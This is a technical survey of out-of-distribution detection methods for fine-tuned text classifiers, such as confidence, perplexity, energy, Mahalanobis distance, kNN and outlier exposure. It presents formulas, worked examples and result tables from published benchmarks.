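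confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))).

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, and cos θ measures how closely z points towards the best-matching label, where 1 means it points exactly at that label. For a classifier with 20 newsgroup topics, a typical post might have a length of 8 and a cosine of 0.9, giving a confidence of 0.99. Halving the length lowers the confidence to 0.70, and halving the cosine lowers it to 0.75. A post with weak or oddly combined evidence can therefore score as an outlier even though the classifier was trained without any outliers.

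The filter also explains many of the failures. Because it keeps only what distinguishes the training labels, an outlier can be obviously different from the training data and still produce a z like that of an in-distribution input. A newsgroup post about "terrible weather" might do this.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this overlap matters for a network trained on each of five image datasets. A score based on all the output probabilities had a mean AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on how common the outlier's z was among the training data reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to a mixture of excessive confidence on outliers and justified doubt about ambiguous in-distribution images, and the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, which no score computed from z can correct. The 7.4-point figure depends on how well they estimated the density of z, since a better estimate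 would attribute less to overlap.

Overlap almost vanished in pre-trained networks, but these networks were trained on different datasets, such as pets, flowers and satellite images, which may be easier to tell apart. All the experiments used images, with outliers drawn from unrelated datasets, and according to the paper, confidence may be less effective on other kinds of outlier.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

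Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that adjusting the score cannot fix the underlying problem. Low confidence means that the classifier does not strongly favour any one of its labels, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different source. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats.

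Some ID inputs, like the point (0, 0) in the example above, are ambiguous and get low confidence. To measure this, Li and colleagues selected photographs to which people had assigned more than one label from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these images than about other ID images, and the AUROC for telling them from outliers was only about 60%. Some outliers also get high confidence. Across 14 ImageNet models, when the threshold on logit-based scores was set to accept 95% of ID images, it also accepted over 60% of outliers on average.

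The text experiment used BART, a pre-trained transformer, fine-tuned on MNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, the confidence-based scores accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs and more than 92% of QNLI pairs. Accepting pairs at random at the same rate would accept about 95% of any dataset, so these scores were almost useless for telling SNLI or QNLI from MNLI.

SNLI is a poor example of failed outlier detection because it has the same three labels as MNLI, so a good classifier should accept most of its pairs and label them correctly. QNLI is a better example. Its task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and MNLI's labels don't properly fit such pairs.

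The general argument is also a stronger objection to using confidence to identify a text's source than to using it to decide when to abstain. If a classifier labels a restaurant review correctly and with high confidence, its confidence did not signal the change of source, but the developer may not care. Li and colleagues themselves say that for many applications, good generalisation is preferable to detection when the shift is mild.

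### Perplexity as an outlier score

If confidence can't register background shift, a developer might measure directly how unusual the text is. A language model can do this, since it gives a probability to each word based on the words before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number for the whole text. For a text of T words,

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

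If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the words of a three-word text, the probabilities have a product of 0.001 and a geometric mean of 0.1, so the perplexity is 1/0.1, or 10. On average, each word was as hard for the model to predict as a random choice among ten equally likely words. A high perplexity means the text is unusual for the model, so perplexity can serve as an outlier score. The formula printed by Arora and colleagues lacks the minus sign of the standard definition and therefore gives the reciprocal, 0.1 in this example. Their results make sense only if a higher perplexity marks an outlier, as in the standard definition.

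Perplexity depends on both s and b, because a language model has to predict every word, including words unrelated to the label. Averaging over words keeps long texts from scoring as outliers just because they are long.

Text that is improbable under the training distribution isn't necessarily more probable under another one, however. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and a language model trained on ID text estimates only the denominator. A better language model may therefore not be a better detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID inputs that are numbers from a normal distribution around 0 and outliers from one around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data that flags the numbers with the lowest density, which are those furthest from 0 in either direction, has an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating higher numbers as more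 likely outliers gives 92.1%, because ID inputs far below 0 are no longer flagged, but a developer would have to know that outliers lie above 0.

### Unseen classes and new domains

Arora and colleagues first compared confidence and density scores on simulated data from normal distributions, where they could control each shift. Confidence worked better under semantic shift and density worked better under background shift, as the theory predicts. Small shifts, where the ID and OOD distributions largely overlapped, were still difficult to detect with density.

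They then tested real text, using RoBERTa's confidence and the perplexity of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They fine-tuned both models on ID data. For comparison, they also trained a simple detector on word counts from both the ID and the OOD text, and tested it on held-out examples. A developer couldn't build this detector without knowing the outliers in advance, but it shows how well word counts alone can separate the two kinds of text.

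For semantic shift, they trained the models on some classes of a dataset and used the others as outliers. The values are AUROCs in percent:

| ID classes | OOD classes | Confidence | Perplexity | Word-count detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 most frequent news categories | Other 36 categories | 78.9 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| 4 DBPedia categories | Other 10 categories | 88.8 | 75.4 | 99.6 |

The news items all come from HuffPost and the DBPedia texts all come from Wikipedia, so style and source hardly change. Confidence beats perplexity on both pairs. It also beats the detector trained on outliers on news, but on DBPedia that detector separates the classes almost perfectly. Confidence evidently misses many DBPedia outliers that differ plainly in vocabulary, as one would expect if the classifier keeps only the features that distinguish its own four labels.

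For background shift, Arora and colleagues used pairs of datasets with the same or nearly the same task. The next table sorts their results by the change in RoBERTa's accuracy from the ID test set to the OOD test set.

| Trained on → outliers from | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC, confidence (%) | AUROC, perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE → SNLI | +6.9 | 45.1 | 81.2 |
| RTE → MNLI | +2.2 | 55.5 | 81.4 |
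| SST-2 → Yelp | +0.6 | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| IMDb → Yelp | −0.1 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | −1.8 | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| MNLI → SNLI | −4.4 | 56.1 | 75.7 |
| Yelp → IMDb | −5.0 | 61.8 | 86.6 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | −6.3 | 82.6 | 96.9 |
| MNLI → RTE | −8.3 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | −9.3 | 85.9 | 98.9 |
| SNLI → MNLI | −12.2 | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| SNLI → RTE | −22.6 | 78.7 | 94.6 |

Perplexity does better on 11 of the 12 pairs. The word-count detector has an AUROC of at least 96.7% on every pair, so the change of source is obvious in the text. Yet the confidence of a classifier trained on SST-2 distinguishes SST-2 text from Yelp reviews only slightly better than guessing.

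Confidence partly detects these shifts, whereas in an ideal classifier it would not detect them at all. It detects them best where accuracy falls. On the seven pairs where accuracy rises or falls by no more than 5 points, the AUROC for confidence averages 58.5% and never exceeds 67.1%. On the five pairs with larger falls, it averages 79.9% and is always at least 75.6%. Perplexity shows no such division, averaging 85.6% on the first group and 91.0% on the second.

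Part of this pattern probably comes from how clear the texts are. Confidence works well for detecting SST-2 sentences when the classifier was trained on full-length reviews, but poorly for detecting full-length reviews when it was trained on SST-2. SST-2 is also the hardest of the three sentiment datasets when a classifier is trained and tested on the same one, with 93.8% accuracy compared with 95.5% on IMDb and 98.2% on Yelp. The ambiguity of short reviews may therefore explain part of this result and of the earlier results with SST-2.

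The sample is small, with only twelve dataset pairs from two types of task. RTE has two labels while SNLI and MNLI have three, so pairs that combine RTE with either one involve more than a change of background. Arora and colleagues also tested genres within MNLI, such as telephone calls and fiction, and found that confidence had an AUROC near 50%. This fits the 2020 result that transformers lose little accuracy between MNLI genres.

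### Changing the amount of shift

Pairs of datasets differ in many ways, so Arora and colleagues also varied each shift in steps. For background shift, they appended passages of 25 to 200 words to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia text for the ID examples and online comments for the OOD examples. Detection with perplexity improved as the passages grew longer, while detection with confidence changed less. For semantic shift, they started with 40 news categories as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. Detection with confidence changed more in this experiment. But moving categories also reduces the number of labels the classifier chooses among, so the experiment doesn't vary semantic shift alone.

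A larger classifier narrowed the gap between confidence and perplexity on one domain change. With IMDb as ID and Yelp as OOD, replacing RoBERTa base with RoBERTa large raised the AUROC for confidence from 67.1% to 74.5%, while a larger GPT-2 lowered the AUROC for perplexity from 77.9% to 75.5%. On unseen news categories, both AUROCs stayed about the same. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier had learned some background features. This is plausible, because its confidence could then respond to them, but one pair of datasets is weak evidence for an effect of model size.

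### Texts that defeat both scores

Both scores did badly on most challenge sets, which researchers build to expose particular weaknesses in a model. In the table below, MNLI is the ID data for every set except the edited IMDb reviews. The values are AUROCs in percent:

| Challenge set | What changes | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Sentence pairs share many words, but one doesn't follow from the other | 55.0 | 98.3 |
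| Edited IMDb reviews | People make small edits that reverse the verdict | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| Antonym | One word becomes its opposite | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | The answer depends on quantities | 75.8 | 27.5 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" is added five times | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" is added once | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" is added once | 60.5 | 44.5 |
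| Spelling errors | One word is misspelled | 57.7 | 43.9 |

HANS consists of pairs such as "The judge near the lawyers laughed" and "The lawyers laughed". In MNLI, one sentence is more likely to follow from another when they share many words, so a classifier can learn to predict the label from shared words. On HANS this cue is strong but misleading, so confidence stays high. Arora and colleagues class HANS as background shift because of its rigid sentence templates, but they attribute the failure of confidence to features that predicted the label in training and no longer do, which is closer to semantic shift by their own definitions. The failure also shows a limit of the ideal classifier, whose probabilities are right only for the training distribution.

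Perplexity identifies the HANS templates almost perfectly but fails on repetition. Once a phrase has appeared, the language model can easily predict it the next time. If a 20-word text has a perplexity of 50 and someone adds 20 words whose perplexity in that context is 2, the perplexity of the whole text falls to √(50 × 2), or 10. The text now looks more ordinary, even though nobody would write it. Antonym pairs repeat almost an entire sentence, so the outlier has a lower perplexity than the in-distribution input in more than 95% of cases. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

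Reversing the score is not a solution here, since the AUROC for SST-2 and Yelp would fall from 98.7% to 1.3%. It was not a solution for the bag of words in 2020 either. The word overlap and negation sets add a single short phrase, and Arora and colleagues attribute the failures on these sets to the small size of the shift. A small shift could explain an AUROC near 50%, but not why both values are below 50%.

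### When success at generalisation undoes detection

Robust text classifiers are supposed to both generalise to OOD text and detect it, but these goals can conflict when the domain changes. A classifier that handles Yelp reviews as well as the film reviews it was trained on should be confident about both, so its confidence can't be used to separate them. Better OOD generalisation can therefore make OOD detection look worse if the detection test counts every text from a new source as an outlier. In the most extreme case, RoBERTa trained on RTE was more accurate on SNLI than on RTE, and the AUROC for confidence fell below 50%.

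Training a classifier to detect outliers can damage generalisation. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels on examples from an extra set of outliers. This improved detection of unseen classes on most of their image benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10%, compared with ordinary training, on images that had changed in style or quality but kept their labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report the same problem in *The Best of Both Worlds* for leading detection methods, whose accuracy could drop sharply with even minor noise in the image. They propose a training method that separates the two aims, and report that it detects outliers as well as the best methods without losing generalisation. If that result holds up, the damage comes from particular training methods and can be avoided.

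The conflict disappears if texts that the classifier handles well don't need to be flagged. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes this view of images with covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves their labels valid, much like background shift in text. It proposes that models accept such images and flag only unseen classes, and finds that leading detectors often reject images they should accept. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a compatible definition of detection as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

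This reply is convincing for Yelp reviews, where the low AUROC for confidence is not a defect. RoBERTa trained on SST-2 labels 94.4% of them correctly. A detector based on perplexity could identify nearly all of them as coming from a new source, but a system that abstained on them would discard about 944 correct answers per 1,000 reviews to avoid 56 mistakes.

The reply is weaker where the labels still apply but the model often predicts them wrongly. RoBERTa trained on SNLI mislabels about a third of RTE pairs, and a classifier can be confidently wrong on HANS. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) similarly argues that a covariate shift in images can remove information the model needs, and that the model may still answer confidently, so its answer should be discarded. The paper adds that there is no agreed point at which a harmless change becomes a disabling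 one. Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier to the new domain when the shift is mostly in the background, but prefer abstention in areas such as healthcare, where a wrong answer does more harm.

According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some researchers count every covariate-shifted input as ID, others count every one as OOD, and Averly and Chao decide each case by whether the model's prediction is correct. Their criterion would accept the correctly labelled Yelp reviews and flag the mistakes on HANS. But it makes "OOD" depend on the model as well as the source of the text, so two classifiers trained on the same reviews could have different outliers.

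## Other outlier scores compared with confidence

Confidence uses only one number from a classifier's output. Other outlier scores use more of what the same fine-tuned classifier computes, either its logits or the internal representation that its output layer takes as input. *MahaVar* (2026) and similar papers call these scores post-hoc because a developer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

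### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest alternative skips the softmax and uses the highest logit with its sign reversed:

score(x) = −max_y z_y.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

energy(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

High energy marks an outlier. Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into three topics, motorcycles, baseball and space, and receives these posts:

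| Post | Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle repair (ID) | 9, 5, 5 | 0.96 | 9 | −9.04 |
| Motorcycle engines compared with rocket engines (ID) | 8, 0, 8 | 0.50 | 8 | −8.69 |
| Recipe (OOD) | 5, 1, 1 | 0.96 | 5 | −5.04 |

Each of the recipe's logits is 4 lower than the corresponding logit for the repair post. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so both posts get the same confidence. The most likely outlier by confidence is the post about engines, which belongs to two topics at once, whereas the most likely outlier by energy is the recipe.

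Energy and the maximum logit usually rank inputs similarly. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the maximum logit. With K labels, confidence lies between 1/K and 1, so energy differs from the negative maximum logit by at most log K, which is 0.69 for two labels and 5.0 for 150.

In an example from their image experiments, the confidences of an ID image and an outlier are 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores rank the two images correctly, so the wider spacing is not an advantage in itself. The averages over six outlier sets are better evidence. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and confidence had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

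Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID inputs. However, adding the same amount to every logit of an input leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly fix the overall level that energy measures. With two labels, each training step also pushes one logit up as hard as it pushes the other down. If the logits end up as z and −z, then confidence, maximum logit and energy all depend only on the size of z and rank inputs identically. Energy should therefore have little advantage over confidence in a two-label film review classifier and more in a classifier with many labels.

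### Temperature scaling and ODIN

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed for images, keeps the highest softmax probability but changes how the classifier arrives at it. Its first step divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

p_T(y | x) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

With two labels, changing the temperature T never changes the order of the inputs by confidence, because a wider gap between the logits still means higher confidence. With three or more labels, the order can change. For example, if one input's highest logit leads the other two by 3 each, and another's leads by 2 and 10, their confidences are 0.91 and 0.88 at T = 1 but 0.40 and 0.46 at T = 10. As T grows, the order approaches the one given by the highest logit minus the average logit. No temperature can separate the recipe from the repair post, because the gaps between their logits are the same.

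ODIN's second step shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the model's highest class probability, then scores the shifted input. This helps if the shift raises confidence more for ID inputs than for outliers. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can, so a version for text would have to shift the word embeddings. The main trials on text described below include neither the full ODIN method nor the maximum logit.

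### Distance from the training data

The output layer takes as input a representation h, which in RoBERTa-base is a list of 768 numbers. A distance-based score measures how far h is from the representations of the training texts.

To use the Mahalanobis distance, a developer first runs the labelled training texts through the classifier and averages their representations within each class c, which gives a mean μ_c. The developer then computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the representations vary around their class means in each direction. The score of a new text is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

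score(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which the training texts vary little. Suppose the texts have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. A text 2 units from the mean in the first direction scores 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units from the mean in the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

Confidence in a two-label classifier depends on only one direction of h, the one that changes the gap between the logits. An outlier may resemble a film review in that direction but differ from every film review in the other 767. Mahalanobis distance can reflect those differences, but not differences in features that the network discarded before this layer.

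The nearest-neighbour score (kNN) is the distance from h to the k-th closest training representation. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around a mean. With k = 1, one odd training text can give similar outliers a low score. If k is larger than the number of training texts in a class, some of the k neighbours have to come from other classes, which can give texts from that class a high score.

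Both distances can fail when representations have many dimensions. *CORE* (2026) notes that the covariance estimate behind the Mahalanobis distance can collapse, and that kNN is prone to hubness. In hubness, a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, which makes outliers appear close to the training data.

### Unseen requests to a virtual assistant

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared confidence with Mahalanobis distance on intent classification, which sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. One of their datasets, CLINC150, has 150 intents, such as transferring money, with 15,000 training requests. The test data contain 4,500 requests with known intents and 1,000 that match none. Both kinds are short requests to an assistant, so this is mostly a test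 of semantic shift. They also used ROSTD, with 12 intents, and SNIPS, where they held out about a quarter of the data as outliers. The results for RoBERTa are averages over ten runs, with confidence first and Mahalanobis distance second:

| Dataset | AUROC (%) | FAR95 (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1, 98.4 | 11.6, 6.8 | 12.5, 7.3 |
| ROSTD | 99.3, 99.8 | 2.2, 0.5 | 1.8, 1.0 |
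| SNIPS | 95.3, 97.6 | 25.5, 12.3 | 18.2, 11.2 |

On CLINC150, catching 950 of the 1,000 outliers means wrongly flagging about 522 of the 4,500 ordinary requests if the score is confidence, and about 306 if it is Mahalanobis distance. The SNIPS result is less certain because FAR95 for confidence varied with a standard deviation of 22 points, largely depending on which intents were held out.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of score. On CLINC150, RoBERTa with confidence did better than a convolutional network with Mahalanobis distance, whose AUROC was 95.2%. On SNIPS, switching from confidence to Mahalanobis distance lowered the convolutional network's AUROC from 93.7% to 87.1%. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models arrange their representations. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, the class means are almost perpendicular and the ID texts lie close to their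 class mean. The ID requests in CLINC150 therefore occupy roughly 150 directions, and outliers stand out in the remaining directions. The convolutional network's class means overlap more.

Distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept their teachers' detection performance with Mahalanobis distance but not with confidence. This suggests that DistilBERT's weak results in the 2020 detection experiment came partly from the use of confidence as the score. Mahalanobis distance also needed fewer training requests than confidence to detect outliers on CLINC150. A variant that measures the distance to a single mean for all classes lost the least detection performance when training data were scarce.

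The remaining errors are mostly borderline cases. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which asks for a different action. Some apparent errors come from wrong labels. The dataset lists a request for today's weather forecast as an outlier, even though the dataset has a weather intent.

### Fine-tuning for distance

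Zhou and colleagues changed the fine-tuning so that distances would separate outliers better. They added a contrastive loss to the usual classification loss. Within each training batch, it pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart until their squared distance reaches a margin ξ. Two texts i and n with different labels incur the penalty

max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²),

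where ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts with the same label in the batch. If ξ is 10, a pair with different labels at squared distance 4 incurs a penalty of 6, and a pair at 12 incurs none. The method uses no outliers, only the ID labels.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four datasets and used text from unrelated tasks as outliers. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the FPR95, averaged over five runs:

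| ID data | Ordinary, confidence | Ordinary, energy | Ordinary, Mahalanobis | Contrastive, confidence | Contrastive, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 labels) | 88.9, 61.3 | 87.7, 63.2 | 96.9, 18.3 | 89.7, 49.2 | 99.9, 0.6 |
| IMDb (2 labels) | 94.7, 40.6 | 93.9, 49.5 | 99.8, 0.7 | 93.9, 46.3 | 100, 0 |
| TREC (6 labels) | 98.1, 7.6 | 98.0, 10.4 | 99.0, 2.7 | 97.6, 6.5 | 99.3, 0.4 |
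| 20 Newsgroups (20 labels) | 94.6, 30.5 | 96.5, 15.8 | 98.3, 7.3 | 90.9, 32.6 | 98.9, 6.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the score. Averaged over the four datasets, replacing confidence with Mahalanobis distance reduces FPR95 from 35.0% to 7.3%, and adding contrastive training reduces it to 1.7%. Contrastive training has little effect on detection with confidence, probably because it rearranges the representations in ways that hardly affect the gaps between logits. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

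These outliers differ from the ID text in genre and subject as well as in label. Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test, using one held-out class of a dataset as the outliers. On 20 Newsgroups, the AUROC was 76.4% for confidence, 77.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 78.5% for Mahalanobis distance with contrastive training. On TREC, the combination had a higher AUROC than confidence (76.6% against 73.7%) but a worse FPR95 (61.3% against 56.5%). Near-perfect detection of unrelated text is therefore weak evidence that a score can detect a missing category within the same collection.

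### Detection without labels

Mahalanobis distance can also work without class labels. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) measured a text's distance from the mean of all ID texts at each of a transformer's 12 layers. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single group of examples, then combined the 12 distances into one score. The paper used all the layers because the best single layer varied with the dataset.

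With SST as the ID data and four of the five outlier sets from the 2020 experiment, RoBERTa-base reached an AUROC of 99.8%. The omitted set, WMT16, had been the hardest for every transformer in 2020. On CLINC150, the same method reached only 78.6%. Training the model further on the unlabelled requests, and training it to distinguish them from sentences in books and Wikipedia, raised this to 84.4%.

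Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained with the intent labels, reached 97.1% on CLINC150 using confidence alone. For requests in a familiar style but with an unfamiliar purpose, the labels helped more than the distance score. Without labels, a detector has no information about which differences between requests matter.

### Eight detectors on one model

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. One of them, virtual-logit matching (ViM), measures how much of a representation lies outside the main directions of the training data and combines this with the logits. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with averages where a row covers several pairs of datasets:

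| ID data and outliers | Labels | Confidence | Energy | kNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines; other news categories | 7 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| News headlines; tweets | 7 | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| News headlines; reviews (3 sets) | 7 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 93.2 |
| Newsgroups; other subject areas (6 pairs) | 4 or 5 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
| Reviews; reviews from another source (6 pairs) | 2 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
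| News headlines; scrambled headlines | 7 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 60.7 |

kNN beats confidence in every row. ViM usually does too, but it is worse when the outliers are long IMDb or Yelp reviews and the ID texts are short headlines. Two of the other detectors, DICE and KL-matching, did worse than confidence on every dataset in the benchmark, although both are newer and more complicated. Baran and colleagues used the settings from the original image papers, so tuning might have helped them.

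The scrambled headlines contain random words from the same news categories. No detector recognises them well, which suggests that the classifier relies largely on which words occur, not on their order.

Baran and colleagues conclude that energy improves on confidence only under semantic shift. But in their benchmark, the classifiers tested on background shift all have two labels and the others have at least four, so the number of labels could also explain the difference. In Zhou's results, the SST-2 and IMDb classifiers have two labels and are tested on semantic shift, yet energy does slightly worse than confidence. On 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 labels, energy does better. The number of labels therefore seems to matter more than the type of shift, as one would expect if two-label classifiers produce nearly mirrored logits.

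kNN's lead of 10 points on reviews from another source is also less useful than it looks, because the classifier's labels still fit those reviews. On unseen news categories and newsgroup subjects, where abstention is clearly right, its lead is 6 and 4 points.

The experimental setup can affect results as much as the choice of score. For a classifier trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, Arora and colleagues reported an AUROC of 57.5% for confidence, while Baran and colleagues later reported 75.7% with the same size of RoBERTa. One possible reason for the difference is that the SST-2 texts in the later benchmark average only about 10 words.

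### Whether any score wins

In the trials on fine-tuned RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance or kNN had a higher AUROC than confidence on every dataset where researchers compared them. It is less clear which distance is best. Zhou and colleagues also tested a form of nearest-neighbour score based on the angle to the nearest ID example. Its average AUROC was 98.2%, compared with 98.5% for Mahalanobis distance, but it was slightly better on TREC.

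Recent papers give little reason to expect any one score to be best. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested energy, kNN and Mahalanobis distance on text representations as baselines for its own method of detecting harmful text. On toxicity benchmarks, kNN's AUROC was mostly between 80% and 84%, but its FPR95 was above 80%, so most toxic texts passed as ordinary. On another group of tests, its AUROC ranged from 22% to 67%. Toxic text need not look unusual, so detecting it is harder than noticing a recipe among film reviews.

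The ranking of logit-based scores can depend on the outliers. Li and colleagues found that, for one ImageNet classifier, the maximum logit accepted 80.4% of one set of outliers and confidence accepted 77.4%. On images of textures, the maximum logit accepted 54.4% and confidence accepted 66.2%. According to *BootOOD* (2025), post-hoc scores for images often stop improving when outliers resemble the known classes, much as Zhou and colleagues found for held-out newsgroups. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to select a detector under a limited budget, notes that researchers often assume a detector's benchmark performance will carry over to deployment.

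### Outlier exposure

Every score so far works without examples of outliers. Outlier exposure changes the classifier instead, by training it to be uncertain on a collection of them. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

loss = average of −log p(y | x) over ID examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′) over outliers x′.

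The second term is smallest when the classifier gives all K labels the same probability. With two labels, an outlier with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 contributes 1.97, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.69. The constant λ sets this term's weight. The outlier score is still negative confidence, but training now directly penalizes high confidence on unfamiliar text.

For text, they trained GRU classifiers and then continued the training with sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers. They tested on other sources, using the false alarm rate on ID texts when the threshold catches 90% of outliers:

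| ID data | False alarms before (%) | False alarms after (%) | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4 | 4.9 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC | 43.5 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST | 74.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The training outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers closely. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg gave an AUROC of 90.1% on SST instead of 89.3%. But the training outliers do have to be varied and realistic. In the image experiments, training on ID images with added noise did not teach the classifier to detect other outliers. In the text experiments, detection improved when the team processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID text. Without this processing, the network could learn to tell the two collections apart by a superficial cue and ignore their content.

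These results are not comparable with those obtained without training outliers, because the extra data can matter more than the choice of score. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, energy had a lower average FPR95 than confidence both when neither used training outliers and when both did (3.3% against 8.5%). But confidence with training outliers also did better than energy without them, which had an average FPR95 of 33.0%.

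A method has a further advantage if its developers tune it on samples of the outliers in the final test. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings separately for each source of outliers, so Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their results with ODIN's. Xu's best result on CLINC150 also involved training on outliers, but these came from Wikipedia and books, not the test set.

### What it costs to replace confidence

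Confidence detects outliers nearly as well as other scores when the classifier separates its labels well. On TREC, its AUROC in Zhou's trial was within a point of that of Mahalanobis distance. It is also only slightly worse than other scores on held-out classes, where every score does badly, and about equal to energy in two-label classifiers. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that many scores that detect outliers better than confidence are worse than it at separating right from wrong answers on ID inputs.

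The alternatives also require more access, stored data or tuning:

| Method | Access to the model | What to store | Choices besides the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probabilities | Nothing | None |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing | None |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Nothing | Temperature, size of the shift |
| Mahalanobis | Internal representations | Class means and covariance | Layer, texts used for the estimates |
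| kNN | Internal representations | One representation per training text | Layer, k, type of distance |
| Outlier exposure | Trainable weights | Nothing extra after training | Outlier collection, λ |

Storage is rarely the main obstacle. For CLINC150 with representations of 768 numbers, the class means and covariance matrix contain about 705,000 numbers, or 3 megabytes at 4 bytes each. kNN stores 11.5 million numbers, or 46 megabytes, and searches 15,000 representations for each new request. Each further round of fine-tuning changes the representations, so the developer must recompute everything stored for either method.

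Estimating the covariance also requires enough text. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from validation data. For SST-2, this was 872 reviews, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in a RoBERTa-large representation, so the covariance matrix had no inverse. They used a pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores any direction in which those reviews don't vary, even if an outlier differs from them in that direction.

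If a developer uses another company's classifier and receives only probabilities, they can calculate confidence but not energy or distances. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the probabilities don't preserve, and distances require the classifier's internal representations.

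## What pre-training and fine-tuning each contribute to detection

Either pre-training or fine-tuning could account for how well a fine-tuned transformer detects outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested no transformer without pre-training, so their 2020 results don't show how much pre-training contributes.

A clean test of pre-training would apply the same outlier score to one architecture with and without it, and measure accuracy as well. A transformer trained from random weights may learn little from the 6,920 reviews in SST-2, and its confidence could rank outliers badly just because it is a poor classifier.

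### The same network with and without pre-training

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, ran nearly this test on images. They trained a convolutional network on each of three image collections, either from random weights or after pre-training on a shrunken version of ImageNet, and used confidence as the score. The results are averages over several outlier sets and five runs:

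| ID images | AUROC from scratch (%) | AUROC pre-trained (%) | AUPR from scratch (%) | AUPR pre-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.5 | 94.5 | 63.4 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 69.4 | 83.1 | 29.7 | 52.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 71.8 | 73.9 | 30.8 | 31.0 |

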